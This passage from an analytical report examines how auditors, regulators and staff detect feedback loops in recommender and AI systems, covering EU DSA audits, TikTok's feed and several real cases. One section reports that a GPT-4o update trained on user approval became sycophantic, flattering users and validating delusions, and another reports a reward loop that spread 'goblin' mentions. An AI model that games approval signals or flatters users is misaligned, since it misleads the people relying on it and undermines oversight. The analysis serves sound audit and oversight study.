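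- Article 34 requires the platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to public health or to minors, and how its recommender system influences them. It must do this every year, and also before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
- Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has met these and other duties. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data and later publish the report.

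Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the relevant data include data on algorithms. An auditor could therefore ask TikTok for exposure logs and retraining dates, and make many of the comparisons that outsiders cannot. The published reports give little sign that auditors have done this.

### Why a single check suits ledgers better than feeds

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Solarova and colleagues list the five techniques the standard takes from financial auditing. The last column of this table adds invented examples of how an auditor might use each to check a "not interested" button.

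| Technique | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, code or settings | Reads the code that handles the button |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer press the button |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Interviews the manager responsible for it |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence from a third party | Asks a contractor for its test results |
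| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Opens an account, presses the button and records the feed |

These techniques work well for financial accounts. Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above €10,000. If the payment software enforces the rule today, it will probably still enforce it next month unless somebody changes the software.

A feed can behave differently next week even if nobody changes the code. Suppose a user gets 40 dieting videos a day, and pressing the button cuts this to 20. She still finishes most of the 20, so the feed shows her a quarter more each day. She gets 25 the next day, then 31, then 39. An auditor who compares the feed right before and right after she presses the button will miss this rise and conclude that the button works.

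Facebook and Instagram had a control with a similar weakness. The DSA entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling, but according to campaign groups that Holznagel cites, the option did not stay selected. The accounting firm EY, which audited both services, did not mention this as a problem. Checking the feed immediately after switching the option on would not have revealed it.

KPMG, another accounting firm, was more open about this limit in its first audit of TikTok. It could not determine whether the options for changing recommendations had worked properly throughout the evaluation period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues argue that better procedures cannot solve this problem as long as auditors check a system at one moment. That seems right about a single check, but an auditor could repeat the test every month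 or ask for a year of logs. KPMG's difficulty came partly from missing records, which TikTok could have kept.

Relying on the platform's own description of its system is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that every video came with an explanation would have missed these false explanations.

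### How the auditors of four services tested the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked three duties in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
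| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Allow no advertising targeted by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract | Tested that software blocked forbidden keywords |

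Only the first duty concerns recommendations. Comparing recommendations before and after a change is better evidence than finding the right menu, but EY did not report how much YouTube's recommendations changed. Even a large change would not show whether the feed gradually returns to its earlier recommendations.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not test something, while the other services passed despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the results partly reflect the auditors' methods. This is plausible, but they had only one report from KPMG, so it is hard to tell how much of TikTok's result came from KPMG's caution and how much from TikTok's actual compliance. They also read only the public versions, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Their conclusions also call for some care because they work at KInIT,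 which develops the scripted-account audits they recommend adding.

The platform may even define the standard it has to meet. Holznagel found that EY had agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and had let Meta define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. If a video service could likewise decide how many dieting videos are too many for a vulnerable teenager, its feed could pass an audit even if a clinician would say it showed too many.

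### No assurance on the algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may favour certain results because of their programmers' biases. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn. He calls the statement a white flag and argues that an auditor who suspects a problem with an algorithm should investigate it.

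EY did examine some parts of YouTube's system. For instance, it inspected code and model documentation and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. This check could reveal a false description of the recommender, but not a feedback loop. A service can truthfully state that it uses watch time even if doing so amplifies chance differences in what people watched early on.

The EU's detailed audit rules give auditors some room to avoid testing algorithms, because they require such tests only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" about compliance after other checks. But Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers have already supplied plenty of reasons for doubt, and that auditors are free to do more than the rule requires.

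He is less certain how far the rules require auditors to make their own assessment of the risks. Auditors must analyse whether the platform identified its risks diligently and whether its measures are effective, but most of the detail in the rules concerns the platform's procedures. EY's audit of YouTube focused on procedures. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube had used to score each risk, but it is unclear whether EY questioned them or assessed any risk independently.

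### Three rounds of reports

The table gives examples from each round, based on Holznagel's work and two later reviews, Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and Scott and Jahangir's (2026) *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

| Published | Who audited whom | What happened where regulators were investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | EY: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat. KPMG: TikTok, AliExpress. Deloitte: LinkedIn, Booking.com. FTI Consulting: X | No conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Negative opinions on X |
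| November 2025 | BDO replaced FTI at X. AliExpress also changed auditor, and the other 17 services from the first round kept theirs | BDO gave no conclusion on X |
| Late 2026 | KPMG: TikTok. Deloitte: Shein. FTI: AliExpress, Pornhub | KPMG and Deloitte left several areas unassessed |

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Albert read all 19 reports and found that most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were "positive" or "positive with comments". Only X received any negative opinions. Four other services received no conclusion, so the remaining 14 apparently received positive opinions, with or without comments.

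That share is poor evidence about the safety of their feeds. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a measure and kept its records in order. At least three auditors told their clients to write clearer policies on when a new function needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any existing function should have had one. The 14 also exclude the services that the Commission, the EU's executive, already suspected of having problems, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

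### Should auditors wait for the regulator?

The auditors say they abstain because a regulator may have important evidence they have not seen. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion, because the Commission's investigation of Facebook might produce evidence that contradicted its own. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also abstain because they fear liability, since an auditor who approved a feed might face legal trouble if the Commission later found it unlawful.

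Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. Confidentiality would justify removing passages from the public report but not skipping the work. EY also could not blame Facebook for withholding information, because EY reported that the company had cooperated fully. FTI audited X's systemic-risk duties during an investigation, so such an audit was clearly possible.

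The auditors have a point that an overall verdict is risky when they know someone else may hold contrary evidence, but that is a reason to qualify the verdict, and they could still publish what their own tests found. For example, if KPMG had followed a random sample of feeds for a month, the results would have been useful whatever evidence the Commission held.

Auditors were still abstaining in 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures on transparency, protecting minors and reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at Shein, an online marketplace. Some of these concerned how Shein explained its recommender system and let users change it.

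### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting found basic gaps in X's work on systemic risk. According to Albert, it criticized how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it. FTI also objected to X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to also consider the risk of leaving the posts up.

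X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. BDO's report therefore contained no independent follow-up on FTI's findings.

The sequence looks suspicious but does not prove that X changed auditor to avoid criticism. The DSA does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and Albert notes that other EU rules require regular changes to protect independence. AliExpress, by contrast, moved to an auditor that criticised it. KPMG audited it in the first round, but by 2026 its auditor was FTI, which said that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal and unsafe products to be effective enough. Pornhub kept FTI after it rated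 the company non-compliant on protecting minors, and FTI gave it the same rating the next year.

Still, a platform that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a critical one without making the changes that auditor asked for. Experiments in other fields have tested whether auditors report differently depending on who pays them. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives. Either might make auditors more willing to criticise, but neither would by itself make them better at finding feedback loops. Albert acknowledges that even FTI's criticism of X was mainly about gaps in X's procedures and documents.

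### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's main systemic-risk duties in the first round of audits, and in 2026 it still did not assess areas under investigation. On 6 November 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the proceedings, the Commission announced its preliminary finding that the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed breached the DSA. When auditors wait for the regulator, a feed can go without an independent opinion for that long.

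The British technology-law society SCL summarises the Commission's reasoning, which closely matches the loop in the opening example. When a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. Repeated exposure may then make the user more anxious or dissatisfied with their body, or worsen an existing eating disorder. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not adequately assess this risk.

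It also found TikTok's countermeasures ineffective. Attempts to diversify the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often users got similar videos. Pressing "not interested" might not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something. The invented user whose dieting videos rose again from 20 to 39 had the same problem.

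The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, improve its user controls and test the algorithm regularly. Griffiths and colleagues report that people with eating disorders differ from other people much more in how much dieting content they get than in how actively they engage with it, so dropping viewing time could weaken the feedback loop considerably for them. But likes and searches could still sustain a loop, so auditors would need to compare feeds over several weeks before and after the change.

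Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile* reports that, for its investigation, the Commission interviewed outside experts in fields including recommender systems, psychology and psychiatry, and also used published research and TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission had interviewed specialists in behavioural addiction for an earlier preliminary finding, in February 2026, on features such as infinite scroll.

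An auditor could have obtained much of the same evidence. KPMG had a right to TikTok's data and could read the research and interview psychiatrists. It could not see the Commission's analysis, but it could have done its own. Article 37 requires auditors to have expertise in risk management and technical matters. That expertise should help them find out how a feed works, but not whether its videos harm a particular patient. Holznagel had the impression that the first auditors were reluctant to invite outside expertise.

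It is unclear what the experts did beyond giving interviews. If they explained in general terms how repeated exposure affects vulnerable people, their evidence would help to establish the harm. If they also rated sampled feeds, their work would be much closer to the expert audits described earlier, and their agreement and false-alarm rates would be worth knowing. The Commission has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its evidence is. Its public explanation covers how one person's viewing changes her own recommendations, but not whether retraining on that viewing later changes other people's feeds.

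TikTok rejects the findings. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's claims were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and that users have direct control over what they see. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir still described the findings as preliminary.

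### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The DSA covers feedback loops only indirectly, through its rules on systemic risk, but the EU's AI Act addresses them explicitly. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

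The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing pupils to steer their learning and judging people's creditworthiness, but not recommending videos on social media. Article 15(4) could therefore apply to a school's version of the maths app that stopped offering Ana hard exercises, if the app keeps learning, but probably not to TikTok's feed.

The phrase "continue to learn" may also leave a gap. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital used a fixed model and later replaced it with one trained on the results. It is debatable whether this counts as one system that continues to learn, but the harm to patients would be the same either way.

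Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Awareness may not help much without the other abilities, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed the model's advice despite a warning about its bias. Overseeing a system during use tends to mean judging one case at a time, as the pharmacist does when she approves a dose. A school that wanted to know whether its app was gradually withholding hard exercises would also need to examine pupils' records over several weeks.

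Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

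## Cases where staff or testers noticed a loop, or missed it

The AI Act's oversight rules assume that people who work with a system can tell when it goes wrong. Experiments give some reason to doubt this, but they mostly tested people on unfamiliar systems. There is also some record of what experienced staff noticed in a few real cases, which come from a chatbot company, a child-welfare hotline, a police force and a group of radiologists. Only the chatbot company has described a feedback loop it found in its own system.

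### Testers who thought a chatbot felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated GPT-4o, the language model the chatbot then used. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. ("Sycophancy" here means flattery and excessive agreement.)

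A chatbot can learn from its users much as a feed does, although it writes answers instead of ranking items. In this kind of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that scored well. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

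The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it released the update.

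The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of favourable and unfavourable results would give them.

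OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a *New York Times* investigation, reprinted as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, managers approved the release despite the team's concerns because they prioritised engagement. The newspaper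 relied partly on employees' accounts and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so settling the question would require the testers' original messages.

A release manager can do little with a tester's report that a model "feels off". If the tester reports that the model agrees with people who are plainly wrong, engineers can write 50 conversations in which the user is wrong and compare how the old and new versions respond.

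OpenAI promised to give testers' judgements more weight. It said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the failure, and they do not show how it has treated testers' objections since.

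It is unclear whether the loop ran more than once. Ratings of earlier answers changed the model, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which left little time for ratings of the flattering answers to train another version. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Expert testers who try a model only before release would also have trouble seeing such changes.

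### A loop that multiplied goblins

Another loop at OpenAI had longer to develop. The company's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain these words. OpenAI then trained the models further on answers they had written, which made them even more likely to use these words.

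The habit came from "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response in other modes. The training loop had helped spread the habit to those other modes, which produced the remaining third of the mentions.

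According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, but an investigation found the first link to the cause only after GPT-5.4, when OpenAI and some users noticed a larger rise. A tester who read one answer with a goblin in it would have had no reason to object. OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward signal.

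This loop should have been easy to find, because "goblin" is a rare word that software can count. Even so, somebody had to judge which other words belonged to the habit. OpenAI searched its training data and found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" did, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Flattery and a gradual shift from recovery videos to harmful ones are harder to find, because no single word marks them.

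### Call workers who overrode wrong risk scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has helped them by scoring each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that somebody will report the child again or that the child will be placed in care outside the home. If the placement part of the score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

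After the launch, a technical fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones.

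The workers took the model into account but did not follow it blindly. Their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent after the launch, but it rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct placement score was at least 18. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They appear to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

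Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the model flagged for a mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly treat reports scored too high differently from correctly scored ones.

This does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Suppose a worker averages the displayed score with her own rating of the call and investigates if the result is above 14. Two reports both show 12, but she rates the first 18 and the second 12. The averages are 15 and 12, so she investigates only the first. She has corrected an underestimate without suspecting the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. The researchers add that workers might instead have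 trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

Good decisions by workers can help hide a fault in the software, because if they investigate the high-risk families anyway, there may be no series of bad outcomes to make anyone check it. The overrides would be useful evidence for an audit. An auditor who compared them with the original records might have found that many of the underestimated families had a history that the model had recorded as zero.

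The workers could consult the call and the full administrative records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. Other overseers may lack these advantages. It is unclear whether new staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

This case tested whether people follow wrong scores, not whether they can find a feedback loop. The model was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014, before its scores could influence anyone. A loop could arise if the county retrained it on later cases, because the score affects which families workers investigate, and children enter care only after an investigation. Overrides would reduce this problem. Workers investigated around 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, so the county also learned what happened to some families the model had scored as low risk. These families were not a random sample,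 but without them there would be little data for correcting scores that were too low.

### What the police records could not show

The Los Angeles police used a points system that could obviously create a feedback loop. Operation LASER, a programme against violent and gun-related crime, ranked people by their criminal history and put the 12 with the most points in each police area on a list of "chronic offenders". A person got five points for being on parole, for example, and one for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers received bulletins about the people on the list so that they could seek them out.

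Suppose two men have 20 points each and one of them happens to get the last place on the list. Officers look for him and make four contacts with him, each worth one point. He now has 24 points, so he stays on the list while the other man stays off it, although neither has committed another crime.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined the programme and the PredPol software, whose predictions Ensign and colleagues had simulated with their urn model. The review did not set out to test for feedback loops, and the records would have made such a test very difficult:

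| What an auditor would need | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| When each person joined and left the list | A tick box for "active", with no dates |
| How each person got their points | A breakdown for 255 of the 637 people in the database |
| What officers knew about each person | No bulletins for 42 of the 101 people selected for closer review |
| Why each contact or arrest happened | For about half of the entries, no way to tell whether the programme had prompted the activity |
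| How long officers spent at each location PredPol selected | Two logs with very different totals |

Any loop may also have been weak or absent in some places. Two of the eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited did not use the points at all. Police staff said that a "quality" contact was one involving a gun, so ordinary stops should not have counted, although no written rule said so. Most people on the list had few actual contacts with the police, and officers who tried to contact them failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time.

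The inspector general's review of PredPol lacked reliable data on exposure, meaning the time officers spent in the places the software selected. In the Devonshire area, one log recorded 3,877 hours in 2018 and the other 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. One log relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, while the other tracked vehicles automatically and counted visits to locations that contained police stations. The inspector general could not reconcile the logs, so did not analyse changes by quarter or area. Without reliable hours, nobody could calculate crimes found per hour of patrol, the equivalent of clicks per display.

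PredPol may have been less prone to a loop than the urn model suggests, because Los Angeles used it only for vehicle theft and thefts from vehicles. Victims presumably report many of these crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby.

The police stopped the points system without finding out whether it had reinforced itself. Civil-liberties groups spoke about data-driven policing at a public meeting in July 2018, and the department suspended the chronic offender programme the next month. A proposed revision would have removed police contacts, the part of the score most prone to a loop, from the selection criteria. Audacy's *LAPD to End Controversial Data Collection Program* reports that the police chief instead cancelled the programme in April 2019, saying that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results. CBS News reported that the department kept using PredPol despite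 the discrepancies in its data.

The case suggests that an auditor does not always need to prove that a loop exists. Anyone who read the scoring rule could see that police attention might raise a person's score, and that was enough to justify changing the rule, or at least recording the date and reason for each contact.

### Radiologists who say they notice first

Staff who use a model every day may believe they would notice if it changed. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. All the radiologists had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. They wanted a way to report errors, particularly because, in the researchers' summary of their view, clinicians are the first to notice recurring errors or shifts in a system's behaviour.

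This is plausible for some errors. The radiologists described systems that repeatedly flagged nipple shadows or heart monitor leads as disease. A radiologist who reads about 31 chest X-rays a day, the average in this group, would soon recognise the pattern. But if she and the AI both miss a faint tumour, she won't know the AI made an error.

The study did not measure detection. The researchers did not show participants any AI output, compare their memories with a log of errors, or check whether engineers or monitoring software had noticed the same problems earlier. The participants were also experienced users who had volunteered to talk about AI. One of them said that some doctors accept an answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to argue with the AI.

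The interviews are more useful for showing how a warning can get lost. Radiologists wanted to report errors without leaving the screen where they read images, and the AI experts warned that doctors would not use a slow reporting tool. But the experts also said that a simple "right" or "wrong" was not enough, because they needed to know the type and location of the error. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest a one-click response with an optional comment. If developers train the model only on the clicks, they may repeat OpenAI's mistake of counting approval while overlooking the few comments that explain what is wrong.

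### Why cases cannot give a detection rate

Loops that nobody notices do not produce case reports, so the number of reports does not show what share of loops staff find. If one company's staff find 5 of its 10 harmful loops and another's find 5 of 500, both companies publish five reports, even though the first found half of its loops and the second found 1 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical faults like Allegheny County's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them. The published cases may therefore over-represent unusually open organisations and failures too public to hide.

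OpenAI also does not say whether expert testers had raised the same concern about earlier updates. By May 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. The testers' warning that the April version felt off would have been much more informative if they had not said the same about the other four. Without that record, the warning is hard to judge, because a vague remark can seem prophetic once the outcome is known.

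An operator could measure how accurate testers are by asking them for a dated verdict on every version before release, even if the verdict is "no concerns", and comparing the verdicts with what happened later. This would show the false-alarm rate and how many of the problems that later came to light testers had foreseen. To estimate how often testers miss problems that never come to light, the operator would have to plant problems itself.

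## How far expert reviewers agree in other fields

An operator that asks several testers to assess each new version will often get conflicting verdicts. Some disagreement is normal when qualified people judge complicated cases, and researchers in other fields have measured how much by giving the same case to reviewers who work separately. None of these cases was a recommendation trajectory, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a panel of clinicians or editors would agree on one.

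### Physicians reading the same records

Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, tested a structured form for physicians who read a patient's record and rate the care from 1 (very good) to 6 (very poor). The physicians relied on their own judgement of what good care would have been. The researchers then divided the variation in ratings into differences between records, differences in how strict the reviewers were in general, and remaining noise. These are the shares in *Profiling Quality of Care*:

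| Condition | Differences between records | Reviewers' strictness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| Diabetes | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Chronic lung disease | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Acute illness | 16% | 20% | 64% |

The first column of figures shows the reliability of a single review. If two physicians rated the same records, their ratings would have a correlation of about 0.46 for high blood pressure and only 0.16 for acute illness.

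The researchers asked whether physicians agree more when there is better evidence about what to do, and they counted high blood pressure and diabetes as the conditions with better evidence. The results fit that idea, although the conditions also differ in other ways. Clinicians who audit a dieting feed probably have less evidence to guide them than physicians treating high blood pressure, because there is no accepted standard for how many dieting videos are too many.

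Panels that mix professions may agree even less. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US research, reports that nurses and physicians who examined the same records agreed on the quality of care only slightly more often than chance would produce. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* also found agreement beyond chance, both on whether care was appropriate and on whether somebody had made an error (p < 0.0001). A p-value that small does not require strong agreement, since a kappa of 0.2 would produce one with two reviewers and about 400 cases.

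### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the 2021 experiment, which was larger:

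| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent, so kappa is about 0.35. The agreements include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27 per cent. In both experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

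Many of these papers were borderline. Disagreement fell to 16 per cent when the researchers counted some pairs of decisions as consistent if a committee had marked its own decision as one that could move up or down. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Borderline cases and missed problems need different responses, and an audit form that asks clinicians how sure they are would help tell them apart.

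The committees agreed least on which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common, partly because these choices also depended on how broadly a paper might appeal. Still, if two panels each list the ten most alarming feeds, we should expect the lists to be rather different.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) applies a statistical model to public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 range from 20 to 25 per cent, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the model predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and the actual figure was 26.6 per cent among papers that received a decision.

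### Similar totals from different cases

NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical review. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. The totals alone would have suggested almost perfect agreement because they don't show which papers each set flagged.

Flagging papers for ethical problems is probably the part of the experiment that most resembles a search for harmful feeds. Such problems were rare, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were uncertain which papers to flag.

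Similar totals have also reassured people in medicine. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* describes a study by Hayward and Hofer, in which physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. They judged 6 per cent of the deaths probably or definitely preventable, but they did not all agree. A critical commentary in APSF (2001), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, cites an earlier study with a similar figure, 8 per cent. The similarity is some evidence about the overall rate, but two groups of physicians could produce the same rate while choosing different deaths.

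*How many deaths are due to medical error?* examined the sources behind a well-known US estimate of up to 98,000 preventable deaths. It found that the original studies had not formally assessed how reliably reviewers judged which injuries were preventable.

### More reviewers and the errors they share

Averaging several independent ratings cancels some of the strictness and noise. Let V be the variance between records and E the combined variance from strictness and noise. If k different physicians rate each record, the reliability of their average is

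R = V / (V + E/k).

In the study by Hofer and colleagues, V was 0.75 and E was 0.87 for high blood pressure. For acute illness, V was 0.26 and E was 1.36. The formula then gives:

| Physicians per record | High blood pressure | Acute illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 5 physician reviewers for high blood pressure and 21 for acute illness. If clinicians agreed as poorly about feeds as physicians did about acute illness, and each needed 50 minutes per trajectory, scoring one trajectory reliably would take more than 17 hours in total.

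An audit of a model often does not need a reliable score for each trajectory. To estimate how harmful the feed is on average, it is usually better to have each clinician read different trajectories, because the noise in their scores then averages out across cases. Reliable individual scores matter more when the operator wants to contact particular users or show engineers an example.

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If every physician thinks a record is worse than it is, that shared error counts towards V and makes the ratings appear more reliable.

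Suppose a feed full of harmful "recovery" videos deserves a harm score of 8 out of 10, but every clinician on the panel underrates such videos by 3 points. Each clinician also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 2. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the panel's average is √(3² + 2²/k):

| Clinicians | Typical error without the shared mistake | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
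| 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

With 16 clinicians, the average would settle close to 5, and adding more would make the panel more confident in the wrong score. The commentary in APSF suggests that the veterans' hospital study may have had a shared error of this kind, because many of the reviewers may have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medical error was less serious than people claimed. If so, more reviewers with the same wish would not have helped. Adding people without a stake in the result would have been better, just as a panel on eating disorders could add former patients.

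### Clearer standards and discussion

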